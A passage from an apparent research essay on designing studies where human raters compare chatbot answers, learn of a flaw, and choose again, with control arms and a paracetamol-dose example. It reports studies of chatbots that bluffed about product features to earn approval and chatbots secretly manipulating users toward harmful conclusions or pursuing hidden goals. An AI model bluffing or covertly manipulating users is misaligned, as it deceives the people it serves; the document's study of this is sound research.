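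In one experiment, 39 participants saw the partial return of each path, 43 saw its regret, and a control group of 42 saw neither. The researchers did not tell anyone to use the numbers, but the first two groups' choices matched the number they saw more closely than the control group's choices did. Everyone had learned the same scoring rules, so the display seems to have changed how people judged a path rather than what they wanted the vehicle to achieve. A rater who sees only a corrected dose may likewise judge the two answers on the dose alone. That may be reasonable when the correction is to a paracetamol dose, but less so when it is to a trivial date in a long and useful answer.

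Equivalent descriptions of a fact can have different effects. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the classic finding that people choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than when told of a "10% mortality rate". In the paracetamol study, "four tablets above the limit" and "50% above the limit" are both true, but the second may sound worse. Giving the rater both limits to compare avoids the problem.

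The rater also has to notice the reveal. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), some participants used a chatbot that put a "Sponsored" link under answers containing advertisements. About half of them later said they hadn't noticed it, and hardly anyone clicked on it. More detail may not help. Smith and colleagues' interviewees liked short tags directly under a chatbot's messages, but they rarely used a detailed side panel and described it as overwhelming. A correction of one or two sentences beside the relevant line is probably enough, with the source available for raters who want it.

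Revealing a hidden motive raises a different problem, because a motive doesn't show that the advice was bad. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, told shoppers which books were sponsored and then let them keep or give up the book they had chosen. A sponsored book may still be the one a shopper would most enjoy. Giving it up could be a reasonable response to slanted advice or a protest against manipulation.

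People also interpret motives in very different ways. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 people chat with an AI companion over several weeks, then showed them its hidden goals for the conversations and the psychological profiles it had compiled of them. The researchers report that this changed how all 22 saw the chatbot. Yet one participant decided that it had been "the mastermind of our conversation", while another insisted that the disclosure didn't matter, since nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works to use one. Reversals after a motive is disclosed should therefore be categorized separately from reversals after a factual correction.

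### 5. Record the first choice before any hint

Raters should make their first choice before they have any reason to suspect an error, so even the recruitment notice needs careful wording. *Ads that Talk Back* told recruits that they were assessing a chatbot's personality. Participants rated its credibility and helpfulness before anyone mentioned advertising. They then answered questions about advertising and manipulation, and finally learned the study's real purpose and were allowed to withdraw on full pay. A debriefing study can avoid most of this deception by truthfully telling raters that they will compare some answers and look at some of them again later.

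General remarks about AI can also influence the first choice. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which people compared videos of a self-driving car. Changing what they believed about the car's abilities changed which driving they preferred. An introduction that warns raters about AI errors might make them more suspicious than the raters who produce ordinary training data.

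Specific hints are even riskier. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people were much less likely to admit ignorance when they had AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and they could earn money for accuracy. If raters see a hint before they choose, the researcher may never learn how unsure they were.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) offers a good model for recording a change of mind. Participants judged whether people in photographs were over 21. They answered on a slider with no preset position, because a starting value might have influenced them. They saw an AI recommendation only after submitting an answer, which they could then revise. They could not go back and change earlier answers.

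Before the reveal, a rater should also say how much better she thinks the chosen answer is and how confident she is in the choice. These are separate questions, since she may be certain that A is slightly better or have a vague feeling that it is much better. If she is asked after the reveal, she may remember having been less sure than she was.

If each rater judges several pairs, the researcher should collect all the first choices before revealing any facts. A rater who has just learned that she missed a dangerous dose will start looking for errors in the next pair, so her later labels will no longer resemble the ones developers normally collect.

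### 6. Show both answers and the original choice again

A rater may have read dozens of answers by the time of the reveal, so she needs to see both answers in the comparison again, with a note of which one she picked. The left-right order should vary randomly across raters, because people who aren't weighing the answers carefully may favour one side. But each rater should see the same order both times, because a change in layout could cause her to switch.

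The note telling a rater which answer she originally chose has to be accurate. In the experiment behind *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers showed 50 online participants answers they had rejected as if they had chosen them. This was to test for choice blindness, a failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped for the alternative. A software error could cause the same swap in a debriefing study, and a rater who didn't notice would be defending or abandoning a choice she had never made.

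Reminding raters of their first choice may encourage them to stick to it to stay consistent. Without the reminder, though, the researcher couldn't tell whether a rater had changed her mind or forgotten what she chose. Raters should also be able to report that their first choice was a misclick, so that the researcher can count misclicks separately.

### 7. Word the second question

Three natural ways of asking the second question measure different things.

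| Question | What it measures | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Which would you choose now? | The rater's preference, given what she now knows | "Now" hints slightly that something should have changed. |
| Do you still endorse your choice? | Her approval of the earlier decision | "Still" and "endorse" encourage her to be consistent. |
| Was it a mistake? | Her willingness to call the decision an error | "Mistake" sounds like blame. |

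Only a question about which answer the rater prefers can measure a reversal in the strict sense. A rater can switch to answer B and still deny having made a mistake, because she had no way of knowing the correct dose. Another can admit that she should have read more carefully but still prefer answer A for its other qualities. The second question is therefore best worded exactly like the first, without adding "now". Questions about endorsement and mistakes can follow on a later screen, where they can't affect the choice.

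Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that changing only the question can alter people's choices. In groups of nine, participants compared the same pairs of paths in the delivery game. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" Another group was asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and their choices shifted toward the path with the higher partial return by a small but statistically significant amount. The question "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced a small shift toward the path with less regret that could have been due to chance.

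Another version of the game included tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random location. The researchers asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping they would consider both the points so far and where the vehicle ended up. The intended shift was too small to distinguish from chance, but choices moved significantly toward the path with less regret, so people seemed to be judging the quality of the decisions. The groups were very small, and paths in a game are much simpler than chatbot answers, so the size of these effects may not carry over. Still, the researchers had chosen their words carefully and did not predict how people would respond to them.

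Some questions used in studies of hidden motives would not work for counting reversals. Yun and colleagues asked participants how knowing the chatbot's strategy had changed their view of past conversations. That question suits an open-ended interview, but it assumes that their view changed. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants learned of a chatbot's hidden incentive and then rated their agreement with a statement that it was morally wrong. Someone could agree strongly and still want to follow the chatbot's advice.

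Changing "prefer" to a word like "helpful" in the second question would cause a similar problem. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive or easy to act on. A rater could then switch answers only because she was applying a different standard.

The second question should let the rater keep her choice, switch, call a tie, or say that she is unsure. A tie means that she considers the answers equally good, whereas "unsure" means that she can't decide. No reply should be preselected, since some people will leave a default in place. The first question should offer the same four options. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, adding "I don't know" to a survey can change the distribution of answers dramatically, so if only the second question offered it, the resulting change could be mistaken for an effect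 of the reveal. The researcher should also decide in advance how to count a move from A to a tie, which suggests that the fact mattered but isn't a full reversal.

### 8. Include pairs where the rater was right

If every reveal counts against the answer a rater picked, she will soon learn that a reveal means she was wrong. She could then switch every time without reading the correction. To prevent this, the researcher should mix in pairs where the revealed fact supports her choice. All the first choices are already recorded by this stage, so the researcher can choose a set for each rater, perhaps with six reveals that support her choices and six that count against them. All the reveals should use the same format and appear in random order.

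A careful rater may have made fewer than six choices that a fact could count against. The researcher should keep her in the study with however many she has, because dropping raters like her would leave a sample of unusually careless people. It also helps to analyze each rater's first reveal separately, since she hasn't yet seen a pattern. If raters switch more often as the session continues, they may be responding to the pattern rather than the facts. Even with a balanced set, the study still needs control groups who see no new information or hear about a trivial flaw.

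### A sample screen for the paracetamol pair

A rater who first picked the answer with the wrong dose could see both answers again with the following text.

> Earlier, you compared these two answers and chose answer A.
>
> The NHS advises adults to take no more than eight 500 mg paracetamol tablets in 24 hours. Answer A gives a limit of twelve tablets. Answer B gives a limit of eight.
>
> You may have known this already, and it may or may not affect your choice. Which one do you prefer?
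>
> Answer A / Answer B / Both equally / Not sure

If the rater first picked B, only the letter in the opening sentence changes. The text gives both limits without calling either answer wrong. The buttons name the answers because labels such as "keep" and "switch" would draw her attention to whether she is being consistent. On the next screen, the researcher can ask whether she believed the NHS figure, whether she already knew it, and how much it mattered to her.

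This wording is deliberately mild, so some raters may keep answer A because they don't realise how dangerous the extra tablets are. A version that mentions liver damage would show whether this is the reason. Whichever version a rater sees, the researcher has to tell her plainly, before she leaves, that twelve tablets in 24 hours is an overdose.

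## Telling an informed change of mind from noise and compliance

A rater picks the answer with the paracetamol overdose, reads the NHS limit, and switches to the other answer. Most likely she learned something and cared about it. But she might have switched anyway, because people often answer the same question differently when asked again. Or she might have switched because a researcher had just found fault with her choice. A researcher can't tell which from her two choices alone, but can find out how common each is by repeating the procedure on other raters with one part removed.

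### Wavering

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides the most direct evidence on how people waver between chatbot answers. Ten participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. A model had written one answer with access to personal details about the participant and the other without. When participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, they preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. They were more consistent where they had first called an answer much better (73.9%) than where they had called it slightly better (58.6%).

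The other 32% were not necessarily all reversals, because some people may have moved only to the scale's midpoint, which meant the two answers were about the same. With so few judgments, the true rate of agreement could easily be below 60% or above 75%, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

Other judgments are steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Every second rating was within one point of the first. Agreement within one point is a lenient standard, since on a preference scale one point can separate a slight preference from a tie, and similarity is probably easier to judge than quality. Still, the difference suggests that a researcher can't assume raters will change their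 answers as often on one task as on another.

The re-ask arm directly measures how often raters change their answer when they learn nothing new. Raters in this control group see the same screen as everyone else, minus the correction. It reminds them that they chose answer A, shows both answers, and asks which one they prefer. The delay and the reminder have to match those in the main group. The 68.0% figure would be a poor baseline for a study that asks again after ten minutes with a reminder, because memory and a wish to be consistent would probably lead more raters to repeat their first choice.

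Raters who picked the correct answer are a poor substitute for this arm. The reveal gives them no reason to switch, but they may switch much less often from noise alone than raters who picked the wrong answer. Suppose that 80 of 100 raters really prefer B, the correct answer, 20 prefer A, and everyone clicks the wrong button 15% of the time. In the first round, 29 raters pick A, 12 of them by accident. If the researcher asks everyone again and reveals nothing, about 13 of the 29 switch to B, or 44%. About 13 of the 71 who picked B also switch, but that is only 18%. A researcher who used 18% as the baseline would attribute the other 26 percentage points to the reveal, even though nothing was revealed.

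If raters judge a pair in the same way in both sessions, switches should be about equally common in each direction, because swapping the sessions would make no difference. A lopsided pattern means that something changed between the sessions. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) describes annotators who reviewed their labels of texts as consistent or inconsistent. Of the labels that changed, 69.3% went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", where one annotator had found a problem that another had missed, whereas random slips would have split about evenly. But raters who simply obey the researcher also all switch in one direction, so a lopsided pattern is evidence against noise but not against compliance.

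### No preference to begin with

Some raters waver because they have no view. Ghafouri and colleagues found a person in the PRISM dataset who had scored the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the exchange, a user says "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help. The rater is unlikely to have learned anything between ratings that would explain the different scores.

They examined 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 57% of these to raters having no real opinion and 32% to raters forming one on the spot from whatever stood out. One person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Most of the remaining cases looked like confusion about the task. These explanations are the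 researchers' own interpretations, and they chose the cases because the scores clashed, so the percentages don't measure how common such raters are.

In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the raters scored content about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. A large enough sample would average out random noise but not a systematic difference like this one, which is how removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the difference may be arithmetic, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The ratings also concern the harmfulness of single prompts, so the 18.6% doesn't carry over to choices between two answers. Still, the decision to drop unreliable raters can change a study's result, which is a good reason to make it before seeing the data.

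When a rater with no preference switches answers, the switch isn't a correction, because the missing fact had no preference to distort. The re-ask arm catches raters who change their answers on their own, but it misses those who switch only when given a reason, however poor. Screening these raters out in advance looks difficult, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost nothing about who was inconsistent. The strength ratings collected with the first choice are more useful, because they let the researcher report reversals of strong preferences separately. If only raters who barely preferred answer A switch, the reveal may have done little more than decide between two answers they considered about equal.

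### Going along with the researcher

People sometimes follow advice they don't trust. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, yet followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Some of them may have reached the same answer on their own, so the 61% may overstate how often they deferred to the assistant. Still, a rater who switches may not have been convinced.

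Explaining advice also doesn't reliably help people resist it when it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of people who followed correct AI advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode incorrect advice 37.7% of the time with an explanation and 40.0% without one, a difference that could be chance. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), written reasoning made people more likely to follow an AI's wrong suggestions, while highlighting the relevant passage had no notable effect. This second result favours showing raters a highlighted line and a short fact rather than a persuasive paragraph. Participants in both studies were taking advice from an AI, and a researcher who quotes the NHS may well carry more authority.

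Deference is sometimes reasonable, though. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By the same standard, a rater who can't check a drug dose and accepts the NHS's figure is behaving sensibly. Deference is worrying when a rater would have switched no matter what the researcher said was wrong with her answer.

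A study that reveals only true and important facts can't identify obedient raters, because they behave the same as careful ones when every correction is right. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) distinguishes people who switch to a correct suggestion from people whom a wrong suggestion misleads. To tell careful raters from obedient ones, the researcher needs to give one group a bad reason to switch.

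#### Sham reveals

A sham reveal gives raters a bad reason to change their minds, much as the opposite rules did in the lottery experiments. It appears on the same screen and at the same point as the real correction, but the flaw it reports is invented or trivial.

When a researcher invents a flaw to test for compliance, it has to be one that raters can check on the screen. Suppose the researcher falsely tells raters that a safe answer contains an overdose, and they abandon it. That is a sensible response to the information, so the result measures trust and not compliance. But if the researcher says that answer A never mentions rest, when it plainly does, anyone who switches for that reason didn't check the answer.

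*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) took a similar precaution. Twelve experts scored teaching videos on their own, then saw an AI's scores and could revise theirs. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, keeping only the 26 alterations that an expert could verify from the video. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but didn't mention the alterations. The experts then rated how much they agreed with each of the AI's scores. If you took one altered score and one sound score at random, you could use those ratings to pick out the altered one 77% of the time, against 50% by guessing. This is encouraging, but the experts had teaching experience and an explicit warning, and online raters usually have neither.

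Helping people find flaws doesn't necessarily make them credulous. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), labelers looked for problems in answers that other people had written to mislead them. The writers later judged 71% of the reported problems valid when the labelers had seen AI-written critiques, and 73% when they had not. The labelers also found more of the real flaws with the critiques.

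Sham reveals with invented flaws raise an ethical problem, because raters can't consent to a deception they don't know about. The false claim should be harmless, and the researcher should explain it afterwards and let raters withdraw their data. *Aligning to Illusions*, which also deceived its participants, followed most of this pattern. Participants gave general consent at the start and read a full explanation before they received the code they needed to complete the job. They could withdraw their data and still be paid, but none withdrew it. Even with these safeguards, raters who learn that one researcher lied to them may doubt true corrections in later studies, and online raters often take part in several studies. Invented medical claims always seem unacceptable, since some raters will close the page before they reach the explanation.

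The sham reveal can avoid deception by pointing out a true but trivial flaw. For example, Answer A could misspell "tablets" once, and the reveal could highlight the misspelling. Every group has to see the misspelling so that everyone compares the same two answers. A few raters care about spelling, so not every switch will be compliance. But a misspelling is much less alarming than an overdose, and some raters who ignore it would still give in to a grave-sounding correction, so on balance this version probably underestimates compliance. It is still the better default because nobody has to lie and the result is easier to interpret. Raters in this group have read an answer with a dangerous dose, so they need the real correction before they leave.

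#### Keeping the blind answers separate

Few annotation studies include a sham group, but some keep answers given before a reveal separate from those given after it. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents in online commerce recover from faulty data, and used an automatic judge to score them. To check the judge, they had six university participants review 100 recorded attempts, with three people on each. The participants first decided whether the agent had completed the user's task and whether it had noticed and checked the faulty data. After the software locked these answers, the participants saw the judge's verdicts and reasons and said whether they agreed.

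Before the reveal, the majority of the three reviewers matched the automatic verdict on the task in 76% of cases and on noticing in 87%. Afterwards, individual reviewers agreed with the verdict on the task 84% of the time and on noticing 89% of the time. Zhang and colleagues treated the blind answers as their main evidence because the reasons could have swayed the later ones.

Agreement rose from 76% to 84%, possibly because people corrected themselves. The human majority had accepted 89 of the 100 attempts as successful and the automatic judge only 69, apparently because the judge required evidence for every important claim. Reading its reasons may have alerted participants to gaps they had missed. But the second stage asked whether they agreed with a verdict instead of repeating the original question, which made it easier to agree. The two percentages also aren't directly comparable, because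 one counts majorities and the other counts individuals. Without a group that read poor reasons for a wrong verdict, we can't tell how much of the agreement came from persuasion and how much from politeness.

### Losing track of the first choice

A debriefing study assumes that raters know what they chose and why. Wenbin Wu tested this in the choice-blindness experiment behind *Aligning to Illusions*. In what looked like an ordinary rating job, 50 participants each read 20 pairs of chatbot answers and picked the better one in each pair. After half of the picks, a new page showed the chosen answer alone, and participants were asked to explain their choice. On four of these pages per person, 200 in all, the software secretly showed the rejected answer instead, labeled as the participant's choice.

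Participants objected to 9% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Their reasons for "choosing" the swapped-in answers were about as long as their reasons for answers they had actually chosen, and took about as long to write. On a question about why Lucifer is called the morning star, one participant picked an answer that explained the link through the planet Venus. The answer swapped in wrongly described Lucifer himself as a planet, and as the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun, yet the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

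The 91% may overstate how many people failed to notice. A swap counted as detected only if the participant wrote that the answer shown was not the one they had chosen, so complaints about its quality didn't count. Some participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice better than the answer on the screen. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. The answers may also have been hard to tell apart, since participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time. People might notice a swap more readily when the answers differ clearly, such as when one says eight tablets and the other says twelve.

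For a debriefing study, though, a rater who notices and stays silent is as much of a problem as one who doesn't notice. Either way, the rater endorses an answer they rejected moments earlier, often giving reasons for it. Suppose a study shows raters only answer A, points out the wrong dose, and asks whether they stand by their choice. A "yes" would be weak evidence that they prefer A to B, and a written justification would add little.

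This is another reason to show the original pair again and ask for a fresh choice. Wu's participants couldn't see the two answers side by side on the swapped pages. The experiment had no comparison group that could, so it doesn't prove that a second look would have exposed the swaps. Showing both answers would at least have made participants compare them again, instead of asking them to defend whichever one they were shown.

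### Mistakes that stay hidden

Some reversals come from noise or compliance rather than from raters correcting a mistake. Raters also have other habits that keep them from correcting labels they should change, so a researcher who controls only for noise and compliance will count too few mistaken labels.

A rater who has chosen answer A may defend it out of pride, especially when the screen reminds her of her choice. To measure this, the researcher can show another group the NHS limit before they choose and let them choose only once, so they have no earlier verdict to protect. If 15% of this informed-first group pick answer A, but 25% of the reveal group still prefer it at the end, having already chosen probably kept some raters from switching. The comparison has to include everyone in the reveal group, even those who first picked B, because the informed-first group also includes people who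 would have picked B without seeing the limit.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence that fits existing beliefs, can have the same effect. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult two-option questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants estimated how likely each option was to be right, read an answer by GPT-4, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the model was usually but not always correct. After the research, they were more confident in its answers on average, even in those that were wrong. They ended up right about 74% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4.

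Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants grew more confident whenever they found support for any part of GPT-4's answer. That is plausible, but questions that mislead a language model may also mislead people who search the web, if the easiest pages to find support the wrong answer. Participants moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, so they weren't ignoring the evidence altogether. They were also judging a machine's answer, and people may be more protective of their own choices. It seems safer to give raters the relevant fact than to have them search for it.

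An earlier experiment by the same team, with 192 people, tested a possible remedy. Some participants read arguments for both options before questioning an AI model about them. They were no more accurate overall, but they did better on questions where the model was wrong. A debriefing study could ask raters to note one point in favour of each answer before they choose again. Every group would need this step, since it might change people's minds even if they aren't shown a correction.

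Raters may also keep an answer because they don't believe the reveal. The researcher can use the follow-up question about whether they accepted the NHS figure to report kept choices separately for those who did. The replies aren't entirely reliable, because someone who doesn't want to back down can claim to doubt the correction. The researcher can also vary the source. If raters switch much more often when the correction cites the NHS than when it cites no source, trust in the source matters a lot, though the comparison can't show whether that trust is deserved.

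### Hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. Unlike pride or disbelief, this hindsight bias may not change which answer a rater prefers, but it does change what she reports about her first choice. After seeing "twelve tablets" highlighted beside the NHS limit, she may feel that she half noticed the problem all along, or that only a careless person could have missed it. Researchers are just as likely to misjudge how easy the flaw was to notice, since they have known about it from the beginning.

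Questions such as "Was it a mistake?" and "Should you have noticed?" are therefore poor measures of how avoidable an error was. Researchers can instead ask people who haven't seen the reveal to search the answers for problems. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, labelers who searched for flaws without AI help found the one the writer had in mind only 27% of the time. If a similar share of searchers find the wrong dose, most raters who missed it were not unusually careless, and telling raters to read more carefully would probably not fix the labels.

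### Comparing the groups

The researcher should assign raters to the re-ask, sham and reveal arms at random after their first choice, so that the assignment can't influence that choice. Only the informed-first group has to be separate from the start.

Suppose each of the three arms contains 100 raters who picked answer A, and 20 switch to B in the re-ask arm, 28 in the sham arm, and 70 in the reveal arm. The eight extra switches in the sham arm, compared with the re-ask arm, suggest some compliance. The reveal arm has 42 more switches than the sham arm, so at least about 42 in every 100 raters switched because of the content of the correction. The true number may be higher, because someone who would have switched over a spelling mistake may also care about an overdose.

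A study would need about 440 exposed labels in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the eight-point difference between 28% and 20%. If a researcher can run only one control, the sham arm is usually the better choice. Its raters also waver, so comparing it with the reveal arm removes both noise and at least some compliance. The re-ask arm is needed only to separate noise from compliance.

| Arm | What raters go through | Compare it with | What the difference identifies |
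|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ask | Choose, see the pair again with nothing new, choose again | Their own first choices | Wavering, including slips and missing preferences |
| Sham reveal | Choose, learn of a trivial flaw, choose again | Re-ask | Switching because someone found fault with the answer |
| Reveal | Choose, learn of the wrong dose, choose again | Sham reveal | Response to the content of the correction |
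| Reveal, source not named | Choose, see the same correction without the NHS's name, choose again | Reveal | The effect of trust in the source |
| Informed first | Learn the correct dose, then choose once | Final choices of everyone in the reveal arm | Reluctance to abandon a choice already made |

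## How often people reverse their judgment of an AI answer

Nobody seems to have published a full debriefing study of preference labels, in which raters choose between two chatbot answers, learn of a flaw in one, and choose again. The ten returning participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose between the same answers again, but they learned nothing new in between. Their slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers excluded pairs with slight preferences when testing models. Other researchers have revealed something important to participants but then asked them about something else, such as a purchase, the quality of some advice, or the meaning of a sentence.

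In these studies, measures of how readily people change their minds range from a drop of about 5 percentage points to a return rate of 64%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers revealed and whom they counted.

### Shoppers who find out what they bought

Liang and colleagues, who studied feedback after simulated outcomes (Findings of the ACL, July 2026), also tested their shopping assistants on people. They recruited 200 participants in the United States through Prolific and used ten shopping scenarios. Each participant shopped once for a product that had to meet a requirement set by the researchers, such as a television with 8K resolution. The product list hid the features, so participants had to ask a chatbot about the feature or the price. They then bought a product or left without buying anything.

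Half the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback tended to bluff. In one sample conversation, a simulated customer wanted a television that could play 3D films. The chatbot claimed that all three models could, although the shop's data didn't include this detail for the cheapest one. The customer then bought the cheapest one.

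After deciding, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, while people who had bought nothing learned nothing new. Everyone rated their satisfaction again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
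| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the reveal, participants liked the two chatbots about equally, and their ratings of the bluffing chatbot had no detectable relationship to how well its customers had done. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more truthful chatbot.

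#### What the second group controls for

People may become harsher when asked the same thing twice, and the wording of the second question may also have affected ratings, since it asked about long-term satisfaction in light of the new information. But the second group answered both questions too, and its average hardly moved, so neither repetition nor wording alone is likely to explain a fall of more than a point.

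This check is only partial, because the second group also had a reveal, and for most of its buyers the news was good. Suppose being asked twice lowers ratings by 0.3 points and good news raises them by 0.3. The second group's ratings would look stable, yet 0.3 points of the first group's 1.09-point fall would come from being asked twice, not from the bad news.

The people who bought nothing rated twice without learning anything in between, so they could have served as a small re-ask arm. But Liang and colleagues did not report this group's ratings separately, and people who choose not to buy may differ from those who do. Randomly chosen customers of the same chatbot would make a better re-ask arm.

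#### Who counts in the regret rate

Only buyers could return a product, but Liang and colleagues do not say whether the 64% is a share of buyers or of all participants. The benefit scores offer some evidence, since an unsuitable product counted as −1, no purchase as 0, and a suitable product as between 0 and 1.

Let f be the share of the first chatbot's customers who bought an unsuitable product. The average benefit was −0.16 and the standard deviation was 0.87, so the average of the squared scores was 0.87² + 0.16², or about 0.78. Unsuitable purchases contribute f to that total. Suitable purchases must contribute f − 0.16 to the ordinary average, and they can't contribute more than that to the squared one, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger. Therefore

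f + (f − 0.16) ≥ 0.78, so f ≥ 0.47

A similar argument gives an upper limit of about 0.52. Roughly half of the first chatbot's customers therefore bought something that failed the requirement. If no one else lowered their ratings, these customers lowered theirs by about two points on average, for example from 4 to 2.

If 64% of all participants returned a product, at least 12 in every 100 must have returned one that met the requirement. If the 64% refers only to buyers, that minimum is much lower, because up to 60% of purchases could have been unsuitable. The second reading therefore seems more likely, though the figures are consistent with both.

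By the same arithmetic, at most about 15% of the second chatbot's customers, or of its buyers, bought an unsuitable product, yet the regret rate was 23%. On either reading, at least a third of the returns involved a product that did what the customer needed, and at least 9% of people with a suitable product sent it back. Perhaps they suspected that they had paid too much, or had nothing to lose by returning an imaginary television. These customers resemble raters who pick the correct paracetamol answer, learn that it is correct, and switch anyway. Some of the first group's returns probably had similar causes.

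The most useful figure would be the share of people with an unsuitable product who returned it, which would correspond to a reversal rate over exposed labels. However, Liang and colleagues report only the overall regret rate.

#### Why a return is not a reversal

A customer who returns a television is judging the television, not comparing two answers as a rater does for a preference label. She could return it and still prefer this chatbot's explanations to another chatbot's. She could also keep it because it is good enough, but resent the chatbot for misleading her.

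The fall in satisfaction is closer to a judgment of the chatbot, but each participant had used only one. A customer whose rating falls from 4 to 2 may still prefer that chatbot to the alternative she never saw. In a separate study, Liang and colleagues had 30 people per scenario visit two shops and say which chatbot they preferred, but they asked for that choice only once.

The shopping task also gave participants little reason to keep their original choice, because the researchers told them that the product must have a certain feature. A participant who returned a product without it was partly following instructions. A rater comparing answers about paracetamol has no such instruction, and she may care more about a clear explanation than about the dose. The 64% is good evidence that people bought things they wouldn't have bought had they known the facts, but it is much weaker evidence of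 how often people forgive a flaw when they are free to decide what matters.

### Advice from a chatbot with a hidden aim

Participants in the shopping study learned a fact about their purchase, whereas Smith and colleagues revealed why a chatbot had given its advice. In the main DISARM experiment, 488 people each chose a topic and discussed it with a chatbot that was secretly pushing them toward a harmful conclusion. For example, the chatbot might encourage someone who asked about managing money to take big risks.

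During the conversation, on-screen warnings showed 238 participants the chatbot's tactics and aims. The other 250 saw no warnings. Afterwards, everyone rated five statements about the advice on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers then told them that the chatbot had instructions to manipulate them, revealed its hidden aim, and asked them to rate the same statements again.

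| Statement about the advice | No warnings: before and after the reveal | Warnings during the chat: before and after the reveal |
|---|---|---|
| It was accurate. | 4.91 → 3.93 | 3.76 → 3.15 |
| It was well-rounded. | 4.54 → 3.66 | 3.20 → 2.73 |
| It was biased. | 4.30 → 5.28 | 5.55 → 5.85 |
| It could help with my situation. | 4.74 → 4.09 | 3.70 → 3.29 |
| I plan to act on at least some of it. | 4.24 → 3.63 | 3.23 → 2.81 |

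The two groups already disagreed before the reveal because one had received warnings. The warnings also greatly reduced how far the chatbot moved people's beliefs, but they did so by preventing mistaken judgments rather than reversing them. The group without warnings is closer to a debriefing study because its members judged the advice before learning of the hidden aim.

These participants changed their minds less than one might expect. After learning that the chatbot had been trying to manipulate them, they were on average almost neutral about whether its advice was accurate. Their accuracy ratings fell by 0.98 points, and their plans to act on "at least some of it" fell by only 0.61. These small drops don't necessarily show stubbornness, because the researchers had revealed a motive without identifying any false statements, and some of the advice may have been sound. A participant could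 also reject the main recommendation and still plan to use a minor tip.

The averages don't show how many people reversed their judgment. A fall of about one point could mean that nearly everyone became slightly more critical, or that a third of participants dropped by three points and the rest didn't move. The changes in the accuracy rating had a standard deviation of 1.31 points, so people reacted in different ways.

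#### How much came from the information

Everyone in the experiment was shown the reveal, so there is no comparison group that rated the advice again without it. Participants who had just learned that the chatbot was manipulating them could also easily guess what the researchers expected them to say about its bias.

Participants who saw warnings provide a rough comparison. They already had much of the information, so if people respond to what they learn, the reveal should have changed their ratings less. It did for accuracy, balance and bias. Their accuracy ratings fell by 0.61 points, compared with 0.98 for participants who saw no warnings, so at least the 0.37-point difference may reflect information that was new only to those without warnings. In written comments, participants who had seen warnings more often said that the reveal confirmed a suspicion, while the others more often described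 learning something new.

But the comparison can't show how much of the change came from new information and how much from compliance. The warned group started with lower opinions of the advice, so its ratings had less room to fall. The reveal also gave its members information by confirming their suspicions, so some of their 0.61-point drop was probably genuine. The evidence that new information caused the change is weakest for helpfulness and plans to act, which matter most for behaviour, because the differences between the groups' changes on those measures could be due to chance.

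The experience may also have affected how participants saw other chatbots. In the group without warnings, agreement that AI assistants are generally honest about what they are trying to do fell from 5.03 at the start of the study to 4.52 at the end. The conversation itself could have caused some of this drop, but the drop is still a reason to collect all the first choices in a debriefing study before any reveal.

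### Giving up a book for a dollar

Revising a rating takes little effort, so a choice with money at stake is a useful comparison. After participants picked a book with a chatbot's help, Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 to give it up. The researchers then explained the experiment's purpose, identified the sponsored books, and offered participants the same choice again.

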